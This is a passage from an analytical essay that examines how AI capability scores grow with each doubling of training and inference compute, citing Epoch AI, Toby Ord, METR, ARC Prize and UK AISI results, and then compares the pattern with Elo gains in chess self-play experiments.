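The two models that anchor the index give a way to convert these units to ECI points. Ho and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 units and GPT-5 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 23.8 points. This conversion is not a published figure, but it comes within 2.5 points of Epoch's score for each of the other fifteen models that the paper lists. At the average *k*, a doubling of training compute adds about 2.8 ECI points, and the gain ranges from 2.0 to 3.3 across the three families.

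Twelve models are a thin basis for a rule that people apply to the largest training runs. The family with the largest model also has the lowest slope, as would happen if the gain per doubling were shrinking. Epoch's September 2026 scores also suggest a shrinking gain. From Llama 2-7B to Llama 2-70B, which has ten times the parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, the ECI rises 15.2 points, or 4.6 per doubling. From Llama 3-8B to Llama 3-70B, at about ten times the compute, it rises 6.2 points, or 1.8 per doubling. From Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, it rises 3.5 points, or 1.5 per doubling.

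These differences could be noise. The 90% interval for Llama 2-7B alone is 16 points wide, and the intervals for the two Llama 3.1 models overlap. A small model can also score unusually well if its developer trained it on a larger model's output (distillation), which flattens the family's slope. Ho and colleagues know of no distillation in the smaller Llama 3.1 models and can't explain the low value. They distrust it but kept it in the average because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

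They also assume that better methods help equally at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. A new technique might save more compute at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, which would change *k* as well as *a*. So the evidence supports a gain of roughly 2 to 3 points per doubling over the range of the Llama models, but applying that figure at 10²⁶ FLOP or beyond is extrapolation.

### A year of progress, added up

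Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 4.4-fold a year, or 2.1 doublings. At 2.8 ECI points per doubling, this growth adds 5.9 points a year. Ho and colleagues find that better methods add 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, or 7.1 points. The total is 13 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the best available models have gained since September 2024.

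The same calculation with each family's own slope shows why the agreement isn't good evidence for the formula. Every column of numbers in the table except the first is in ECI points, and small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Source of the slope | k | Gain per doubling | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
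| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 13.0 |

The total barely changes, although the gain per doubling in the third row is only 60% of that in the second. Ho and colleagues calculate the contribution of better methods by subtracting what compute explains from the growth in capability, so adding the two parts gives back the original growth, 0.55 units or about 13 points a year, whatever the value of *k*. One figure in the sum, the 4.4-fold growth in compute, comes from outside this calculation, and the close fit suggests that compute for the frontier models in the paper's data grew at a similar pace. The fit doesn't show whether a doubling adds 2 points or 3.

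The match is also partly luck, because the paper's rate of 0.55 units is an average over a slow period and a fast one, while Epoch's figure of 14 points covers only the fast one.

For an investor, the split between the columns matters more than the total. Larger training runs account for a little over half of the yearly gain under the Llama 2 slope, but less than a third under the Llama 3.1 slope. If compute stopped growing, models would still gain about 7 points a year by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, with a range from about 2 to 12. This assumes researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate, though they need compute for their experiments too.

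### Is the straight line built in?

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve partly because benchmark scores already tend to follow an S-shape as time and the logarithm of compute increase. If a test score is a logistic function of log compute, inverting that function to estimate capability must give a straight line in log compute. For a single test, the straight line is therefore little more than a restatement of the S-curve. The index adds the finding that dozens of tests, with different difficulties and slopes, can be put on one scale and still give a straight line.

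Benchmark designers may also help make the trend look straight. They want a new test to be useful for a while, so they make it too hard for current models but not impossibly hard. Suppose every test takes about two years to go from 20% to 80%, and that this climb is worth about the same number of ECI points on every test. Capability will then appear to rise by the same number of points each year, even if models are improving faster and designers are writing harder tests to keep up. It is plausible that the climb is worth a similar number of points on every test, because the current method assumes that test slopes come from a common distribution and pulls poorly measured slopes towards typical values.

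One reply to this objection is that the slopes differ a good deal, with climbs of 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 points on WeirdML. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the slope within a family, because Meta released the members of each family at about the same time, and a designer's schedule can't explain why a larger model beats a smaller one on the same tests. The objection applies more strongly to the yearly trend.

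Ho and colleagues tested whether their method would notice a sudden change. They generated artificial scores for models whose rate of improvement doubled, and the method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. But new benchmarks in that simulation kept getting harder at a constant rate, so it doesn't show what would happen if designers responded to faster progress with harder tests. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which there was none.

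A different kind of measurement gives the index some support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long a skilled human would need to do them. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating capability to the logarithm of this time horizon and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The index therefore tracks something that also shows up in longer tasks, but both measurements contain a lot of programming and mathematics and could miss the same abilities.

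### Compute figures for closed models

Estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use could be off by a factor of two or more. Correcting them could change the estimated gain from better methods, which depends on frontier models, most of them closed. The slope *k* would stay the same because it comes entirely from Meta's models, whose sizes and amounts of training text are public.

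Overstating a model's compute by a factor of two makes its methods look worse by 0.116 units, or 2.8 ECI points, which is large next to a yearly gain of 7 points. Random errors partly cancel over a trend of several years, but consistent errors do not. If analysts overestimated the compute of recent closed models more than that of early ones, they would attribute too little of the yearly gain to better methods.

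### Six points a year, then fourteen

The rate of improvement has changed. Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, from other models. Reasoning models have had additional training that rewards correct answers, and they work through a problem at length before replying. The best score among models without this training rose by 6 ECI points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year.

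The simple formula fits neither period. With compute growing 4.4-fold a year, it attributes 5.9 points a year to compute. That is the entire gain of the earlier period, although nobody thinks methods stopped improving from 2023 to 2025. In the later period, the formula leaves 8 points for better methods, so their contribution would have had to jump from about nothing to more than half the total.

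A more modest reading is that the formula roughly describes the older kind of training. People generally believe that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed a figure. Its ECI score is 137.6, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4, a gain of 11.4 points over 3.3 doublings, or 3.4 per doubling. Two years of better methods must account for some of that gain. The gain per doubling is near the top of the range from the Llama families, and subtracting a modest amount for better methods puts it well inside that range.

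Reasoning models then raised capability in a way that ordinary training compute doesn't account for. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Under the formula, that 6.6-point gain would have required about five times the compute, but DeepSeek achieved it without training a new base model. Part of the gain comes from R1's extra inference compute.

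GPT-5 is evidence that progress does not come only from larger training runs. It probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, yet it scores 150, more than 12 points higher. By the formula, a gain that size at fixed methods would take about 4.5 doublings, or about 22 times the compute.

The formula describes what happens when compute changes and the methods stay the same. OpenAI changed the methods, so its case doesn't disprove the formula. But a forecaster who knows only that a developer is about to train a larger model can't say how much better that model will be. The compute of the final training run also leaves out some of the compute used to produce a model. If a developer uses a large earlier model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's figure omits the compute used for the larger one. Ho and colleagues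 excluded models trained this way, called distilled models, from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

The date and cause of the change in pace are uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a break in their own data around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. The rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, slightly less than the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. The method raises so many false alarms that the early date is weak evidence against the role of reasoning models. All the models that advanced the paper's frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

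### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to about 60x a year. Ord used the 3x figure, which comes from earlier work on ordinary training with data ending in 2023, so it doesn't account for reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues estimate that each year's better methods are equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 6. They divide the yearly gain from better methods by *k* and take the exponential of the result, e^(0.297 / 0.168), so a small error in *k* becomes a large one in the estimate. Halving *k* with the same yearly gain would turn 6 into 36. The three Llama families give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when they used the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

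The highest figures instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match a level of performance falls once someone has reached it. Between 2023 and 2025, the least compute any model used to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. For individual scores the factor ranges from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly influence the results.

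Catching up is easier than going first because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, copy methods that others have shown to work, and aim its training at well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates some models because their developers optimise for benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' parameters optimise more aggressively. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, so training compute falls by more than total compute does.

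If the average slope is about right, methods at the frontier can't have improved sixtyfold a year. That would be worth 5.9 doublings of compute, or about 16 ECI points a year, which is more than the best models have gained from all sources together. A threefold improvement a year would be worth 4.4 points, and a sixfold improvement about 7.

For someone deciding how much to spend, the disagreement is smaller than the multipliers suggest. Using the Llama 3.1 slope instead of the Llama 2 slope raises the estimate of algorithmic progress from 4-fold to 20-fold a year, but it raises the yearly gain from better methods only from 6.2 to 9.5 points. It also lowers the gain from the next doubling of compute from 3.3 points to 2.0. A developer who believes methods are improving very quickly should therefore expect less from each additional doubling, unless those methods also make compute more productive.

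## What does a doubling of inference compute buy?

Part of DeepSeek R1's gain over V3 came from the compute R1 uses while it answers. That compute costs money for every question, so this kind of gain has to be worth its cost each time.

A user can use more compute on an answer by letting the model reason for longer, by running it many times and keeping the best answer, or by switching to a larger model, which needs more operations for every token. The capability gain from doubling compute differs among these methods.

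### Many attempts at one problem

Repetition is the easiest to analyse, because the model itself stays the same. If each attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

On a single problem, doubling the number of attempts doesn't add a fixed amount to the chance that at least one succeeds. If *p* is 5%, going from one attempt to two adds just under 5 percentage points. Going from 16 to 32 adds 25 points, raising the chance from 56% to 81%. Going from 64 to 128 adds less than 4, because the chance is already 96% with 64 attempts.

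Repeated attempts can produce logarithmic returns on a whole test, with no improvement in the model, if the problems' difficulties are spread over many orders of magnitude. Suppose a test has four problems, and a model solves them on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. With 10 attempts at each problem, it solves 19% of the test on average. With 100 attempts it solves 43%, with 1,000 it solves 68%, and with 10,000 it solves 91%. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points, or 7 per doubling, because it makes the model likely to solve the next-hardest problem.

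*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this on real tests, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, or about half a point per doubling. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of those problems even with 10,000 attempts, since repetition can't help where *p* is effectively zero.

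Repeated attempts with one model can also cost less than a single attempt with another. At 2024 prices, five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. A single attempt fixed 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These figures assume a way to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Software tests do this for code, and proof-checking programs do it for formal proofs, but ordinary maths questions have no such check. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on a set of competition maths problems from 100 to 10,000, the share that Llama-3-8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they used automatic methods, such as a majority vote, to pick one final answer, the biggest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%, less than one point for more than six doublings of compute.

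A better way of choosing among attempts recovers some of the loss. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, with one attempt each. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and a trained scoring function that ranked 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Both gains average less than 2 percentage points per doubling of attempts.

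### A larger model, or more tokens from a smaller one

Llama-3-70B uses about nine times as much compute per token as Llama-3-8B, or about three doublings. Brown and colleagues compared the two models at equal total compute. On two sets of maths questions and on formal proofs, the small model made more attempts and solved more problems at least once. On competitive programming, the large model almost always did better. The small model's advantage on the maths questions also depends on being able to identify its correct answers.

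Larger models don't seem to solve problems in fewer tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models of different sizes from one family on four simple reasoning tasks, such as addition. The larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing returns to size, but their correct solutions were not systematically shorter. If that holds more widely, a user who switches to a larger model can't expect shorter solutions to offset its higher cost per token.

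### Longer reasoning, and Ord's exchange rate

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a two-panel chart of AIME accuracy. One panel plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning (RL) training, which rewards a model for successful answers, and the other against inference compute. In both panels, the horizontal axis was logarithmic and the points lay close to a straight line.

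Ord reads the inference panel as showing a rise from about 20% to about 80% when compute increases 100-fold. That is 60 points in 6.6 doublings, or about 9 points per doubling. He reads the RL panel as showing a rise from about 33% to about 66% for the same increase in compute, or about 5 points per doubling.

Ord's exchange rate follows from these slopes. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL training needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. If 100 times the inference compute lifts accuracy from 20% to 80%, RL training needs 10,000 times the compute to do the same. By the same rule, ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as about three times the inference compute. These figures round the RL slope to half the inference slope. Ord's reading of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute would give about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Ord also found a similar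 slope in OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, where four orders of magnitude of RL compute took accuracy from about 26% to 88%, or 4.7 points per doubling.

RL training was still good value because developers began with so little of it. Suppose the RL stage starts at 1% of the compute used in the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. Each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement, but the first raises the total training cost by 9% and the second by 82%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost 10. Ord thinks the cheap increases are nearly over, and points to a July 2025 chart from xAI that suggested its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for the earlier stage.

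Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much this evidence can support, objecting that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes and that Ord is reading slopes off a handful of points. RL methods have also probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the cost, and in one outside study a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a common one. That study used far less compute than OpenAI did, so it doesn't show what happens at the frontier, but it does show how sensitive the exchange rate is to the RL method. Doubling the slope of the RL line would bring Ord's 10,000 down to about 100.

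The two sides agree that RL training improves models largely by teaching them to use longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gain from using more tokens from the rest by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumes it was developed from. On hard competition maths, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher than the older one at the same number of tokens, and a further 28 points higher when it used up to 30 times as many, or about 5.7 points per doubling of tokens. The extra tokens accounted for 82% of the total gain on that test, 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

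Ord's split understates what RL training does, because the older model might have gained little from 30 times the tokens. Epoch AI adds that RL also lets a model do some tasks that it could not have done with any amount of inference compute. But Ord's split is the relevant one for the person paying, since gaining the 28 points makes every question cost 30 times as much.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

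Ord calls a graph like OpenAI's a log-x chart. Each step to the right multiplies the compute, even though a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. Ord reads the o1 panel as showing 20% accuracy at 1 unit of compute, 50% at 10 and 80% at 100. On an ordinary axis, the rise from 20% to 50% would take up 9% of the width, and the rise from 50% to 80% would take up the rest.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares o1's line with the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*. Those curves come from simply repeating attempts and are also roughly straight between 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's line doesn't show that o1 does better than repetition. Ord guesses that it does, and OpenAI's figures give some support. Voting among 64 attempts, which takes six doublings of compute, added 9 points, about as much as one doubling of reasoning adds in the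 middle of the chart. The comparison favors longer reasoning, though, because the vote started from 74%, where further gains are harder.

Ord would be more impressed by a curve that levels off at a higher score or climbs more steeply. He points to tests by METR in which people given more time on machine-learning research tasks improved faster than any of the models did.

The best-known chart with a logarithmic x-axis shows o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and 172 times the compute. The gain is 11.8 points over 7.4 doublings, or 1.6 points per doubling. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so all of the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning.

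Ord objects to reading the chart as proof that o3 was far better than o1, as many people did, because nobody had tested the two at the same cost. Even o3's cheaper setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest, and its expensive setting used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such a score. Both may be right, since o3 may be better than o1 at any given level of compute and also have gained from using far more of it. Two results at much higher cost don't show how much of the gain came from each.

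The cost is uncertain. ARC Prize first put the expensive setting at about $3,400 per puzzle. In spring 2025 it decided that the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the new upper estimate. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which gives $4,560 for the expensive setting and $26 for the cheap one. The estimate for the expensive setting rose by about three doublings and then fell most of the way back, though the compute stayed the same. ARC Prize says it paid people about $5 per puzzle, so by the latest figures the cheap setting cost five times as much as a person and the expensive one about 900 times as much.

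OpenAI never released this model to customers. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, and The Decoder reports that it scored 41% on the same test at its low setting.

### Effort settings on newer models

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, usually through settings such as low, medium, high and max. On several recent models, the top settings add little. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scores 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max. OpenAI claims that its GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points on a test of long professional tasks, and by 11.4 points at medium effort. By those figures, raising effort above medium added only 1.7 points.

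The results are similar for office work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) rates the model on a test of such work using an Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. The model's rating is 1606 at high effort, 1693 at the next setting up and 1720 at max, where a task costs $17.79. By the standard Elo formula, the middle setting should win 62% of comparisons against high, while max should win only 54% against the middle setting.

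An effort setting isn't an amount of compute, so these figures don't show the gain per doubling. They can even move in the opposite direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for OpenAI's model on a newer test, in which an AI agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. Costs are for the whole test.

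| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, max effort scored 27 points more than no reasoning at about half the cost, probably because an agent that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves. Low effort scored worse than none, which no smooth formula would predict. The choice of harness affected scores more than any effort setting did, but it also left the right-hand scores too close to 100% to show much about effort. OpenAI had already seen something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*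 reports that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories roughly tripled the score with a sixth of the output tokens.

### Where the gains stop

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots accuracy against inference compute for 19 open models. Accuracy first rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis and then flattens. It flattens below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on easier maths tests and at higher compute on hard ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same pattern across the literature.

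The most careful recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave six models far more tokens than tests usually allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). OpenAI and Anthropic released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right. The table compares results under the usual and extended budgets. The last column divides the average gain by the number of doublings.

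| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Doublings | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 3.3 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 6.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
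| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain per doubling is a hundred times larger in the first row than in the last. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems, and the gains varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. All the figures are also on the high side, because the researchers scored each run by its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one.

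The point where gains stop also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models gained mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

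Many runs stopped improving well before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, most failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. In everyday use, a model answering an expert question seldom gets this feedback.

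McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget into ten shorter runs and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five tests, and on FrontierMath the three newest models named (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Repeated short runs are therefore becoming less effective relative to one long run.

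Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in questions that also contained irrelevant numbers or computer code. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the irrelevant numbers and to about 80% with the code. When the researchers didn't set DeepSeek R1's reasoning length, its accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. Length may not have caused R1's decline, because a model may also write more when it is already making mistakes. The decline didn't appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, whereas Opus 4's did.

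The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### The same task or a larger one

A rising inference bill can reflect larger tasks rather than poor returns. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes spending more on the same task from spending more on a larger one. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $2. If a better model does an eight-hour task for $16, the bill has doubled three times but is still 2% of the person's fee. If a user instead spends $16 on the one-hour task to make success more likely, the bill rises to 16% of the person's fee, and three more doublings would make the model more expensive than the person.

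Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling, because it is a one-time gain that ends once the model costs as much as a human. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first case. He illustrates the argument with invented data, so the argument is more a way to sort evidence than evidence itself. Epoch AI accepts that inference costs have to be compared with human costs.

METR compared the cost of improvements made by AI agents and by people on one task, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on people continued to bring better returns. Within a few doublings,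 a larger budget for agents went from a good buy to a poor one. The agents' curve comes from a single run and the human figure from interviews.

### Training once and running many copies

Developers can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. To save inference compute, they can train a small model for longer than would minimize training compute, or train it on a larger model's answers. To save training compute, they can give a weaker model more attempts or longer reasoning. Epoch AI uses this tradeoff to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles output.

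The argument needs two assumptions. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies of a model, which do twice as much work. And multiplying training compute by some factor *x* saves a factor of *xᶜ* in inference compute for the same work. Together they give

*output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)ᶜ*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Epoch AI's earlier work puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training and the same on inference. Doubling either one doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. With *c* at 1, the best division of a fixed total is half for each.

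The formula relaxes the earlier condition that larger training runs remain worth their cost only if value more than doubles with each doubling of compute. If the developer also doubles the number of copies, output grows as total compute to the power 1 + *c*, which is faster than cost for any positive *c*. But this assumes that customers will buy all the extra work at the old price, and Epoch AI deliberately leaves falling prices out of its analysis.

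The value of *c* also affects how pessimistic Ord's conclusion about RL is. He assumes that 100 times the ordinary training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, partly because of results on board games, which makes *c* 1.5. At his exchange rate, RL training compute would then have to grow a millionfold to match a jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. If *c* is 1, it would have to grow ten-thousandfold, which is still far more than anyone could pay for if RL already takes up half the training bill.

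Epoch AI doesn't claim that increasing returns last forever. The known ways of trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, work over a few orders of magnitude at most. The argument can still hold beyond that limit if developers increase both together and keep them in a moderate ratio. It eventually fails for any particular task, because producing a token takes at least one operation and more training at some point stops making a model better at the task. Until then, the gain from doubling inference compute depends on how developers use it. Running more copies on separate work can double output, while putting more effort into one question may add 9 points or nothing.

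## Do games and other computing problems show the same pattern?

Performance in computer chess and weather forecasting has mostly risen steadily with each doubling of compute, though the gain in chess shrinks as a program nears perfect play. Both fields have much longer records than language models, whose tests developers have to replace every few years. Computers have played full games of chess since 1957, and American meteorologists have decades of data on the errors in their computer forecasts.

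### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players use the Elo system, which predicts results from the gap between two ratings. If a draw counts as half a win, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))*

A player rated 1,700 should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 76%, against one rated 1,500. A player rated 2,700 should do equally well against one rated 2,500, because the expected score depends only on the gap between the ratings. Each 400 points added to the gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, and each 120 points about doubles them.

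The Elo scale has no natural zero, since adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes no prediction. It also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, so Elo ratings for its strategies would not predict which one wins.

Elo measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so if each doubling of compute adds a fixed number of points, the odds grow as a power of compute. At 120 points per doubling, a program with twice its opponent's compute has 2 to 1 odds of winning, and one with four times the compute has 4 to 1 odds.

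### Chess programs against copies of themselves

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Each extra ply (one move by one player) that it looks ahead multiplies the work. If each side always had ten moves available, looking four plies ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million.

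Programmers measure the effect of extra computation by matching a program against a copy of itself that searches deeper or has more time. Both copies use the same methods, so better methods can't explain the result. The first such experiment, in 1982, used Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Each extra ply between depths 3 and 8 added 246 Elo points on average, and the average gain was 217 in a second experiment a year later. In 1988, the program TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of search time. In 1994, Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed, with no sign of a decline over nine doublings.

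In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed these results and concluded that most of the matches were far too short. Belle's versions played only 20 games against each other. By his formula, a score of 75% in 20 games is compatible with a true score from 56% to 94%, or a gap of 42 to 478 Elo points. He estimated that detecting a decline takes at least 1,000 games per match.

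Heinz then ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, that searched one ply apart. The deeper version was 169 points stronger at 7 plies against 6, but only 118 at 9 against 8 and 84 at 12 against 11. It lost about 11% of games at every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws became more common. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for diminishing returns than Heinz had claimed. The gain per doubling may have fallen less than the gain per ply, though, because in modern programs an extra ply takes a smaller multiple of the work at greater depths. Heinz fixed the search depth and didn't report how long each ply took.

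More recent matches fixed the time instead. An online report from October 2021, *time odds matches*, covers eleven programs that each played a copy of itself, with one side given twice as much time. The table shows five of them, with the gain in Elo points from each doubling of the average time per move.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws in the longest match |
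|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Fruit gains nearly the same amount from every doubling, about enough to double its odds. The stronger programs gain less, and their gains mostly shrink as the time increases. Stockfish 11, which judges positions by rules that people wrote, gained more than Koivisto, a slightly weaker program that uses a neural network, so rating doesn't fully explain the differences. Guid and Bratko (2007) had already found, from more than 40,000 positions in grandmaster games, that diminishing returns depend on how well a program evaluates positions.

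### Is the shrinkage real, or is it the draws?

Elo can make a clearly stronger player look only slightly stronger when most games are drawn. The developers of Stockfish, for years among the strongest chess programs, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner won nine-tenths of the decisive games, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a gap of only 60 Elo points. Starting games from positions that already favour one side reduces draws. In games of about a minute per side, Stockfish 17 is 72 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings and 164 points stronger from lopsided ones, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*.

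The developers therefore also use a measure that compares pairs of games, in which each program plays both sides of the same opening, and ignores tied pairs. It gives nearly the same result whichever openings they use. In the raw match data, Stockfish 17 played at a fixed speed against Stockfish 14, which had either equal time or four times as much. With ordinary openings, the extra time added 49 Elo points per doubling in ten-second games and 26 in one-minute games, a fall of 46%. On the paired measure, the gain per doubling fell from 66 to 52 points, or 21%. Draws therefore account for more than half of the apparent decline, but not all of it.

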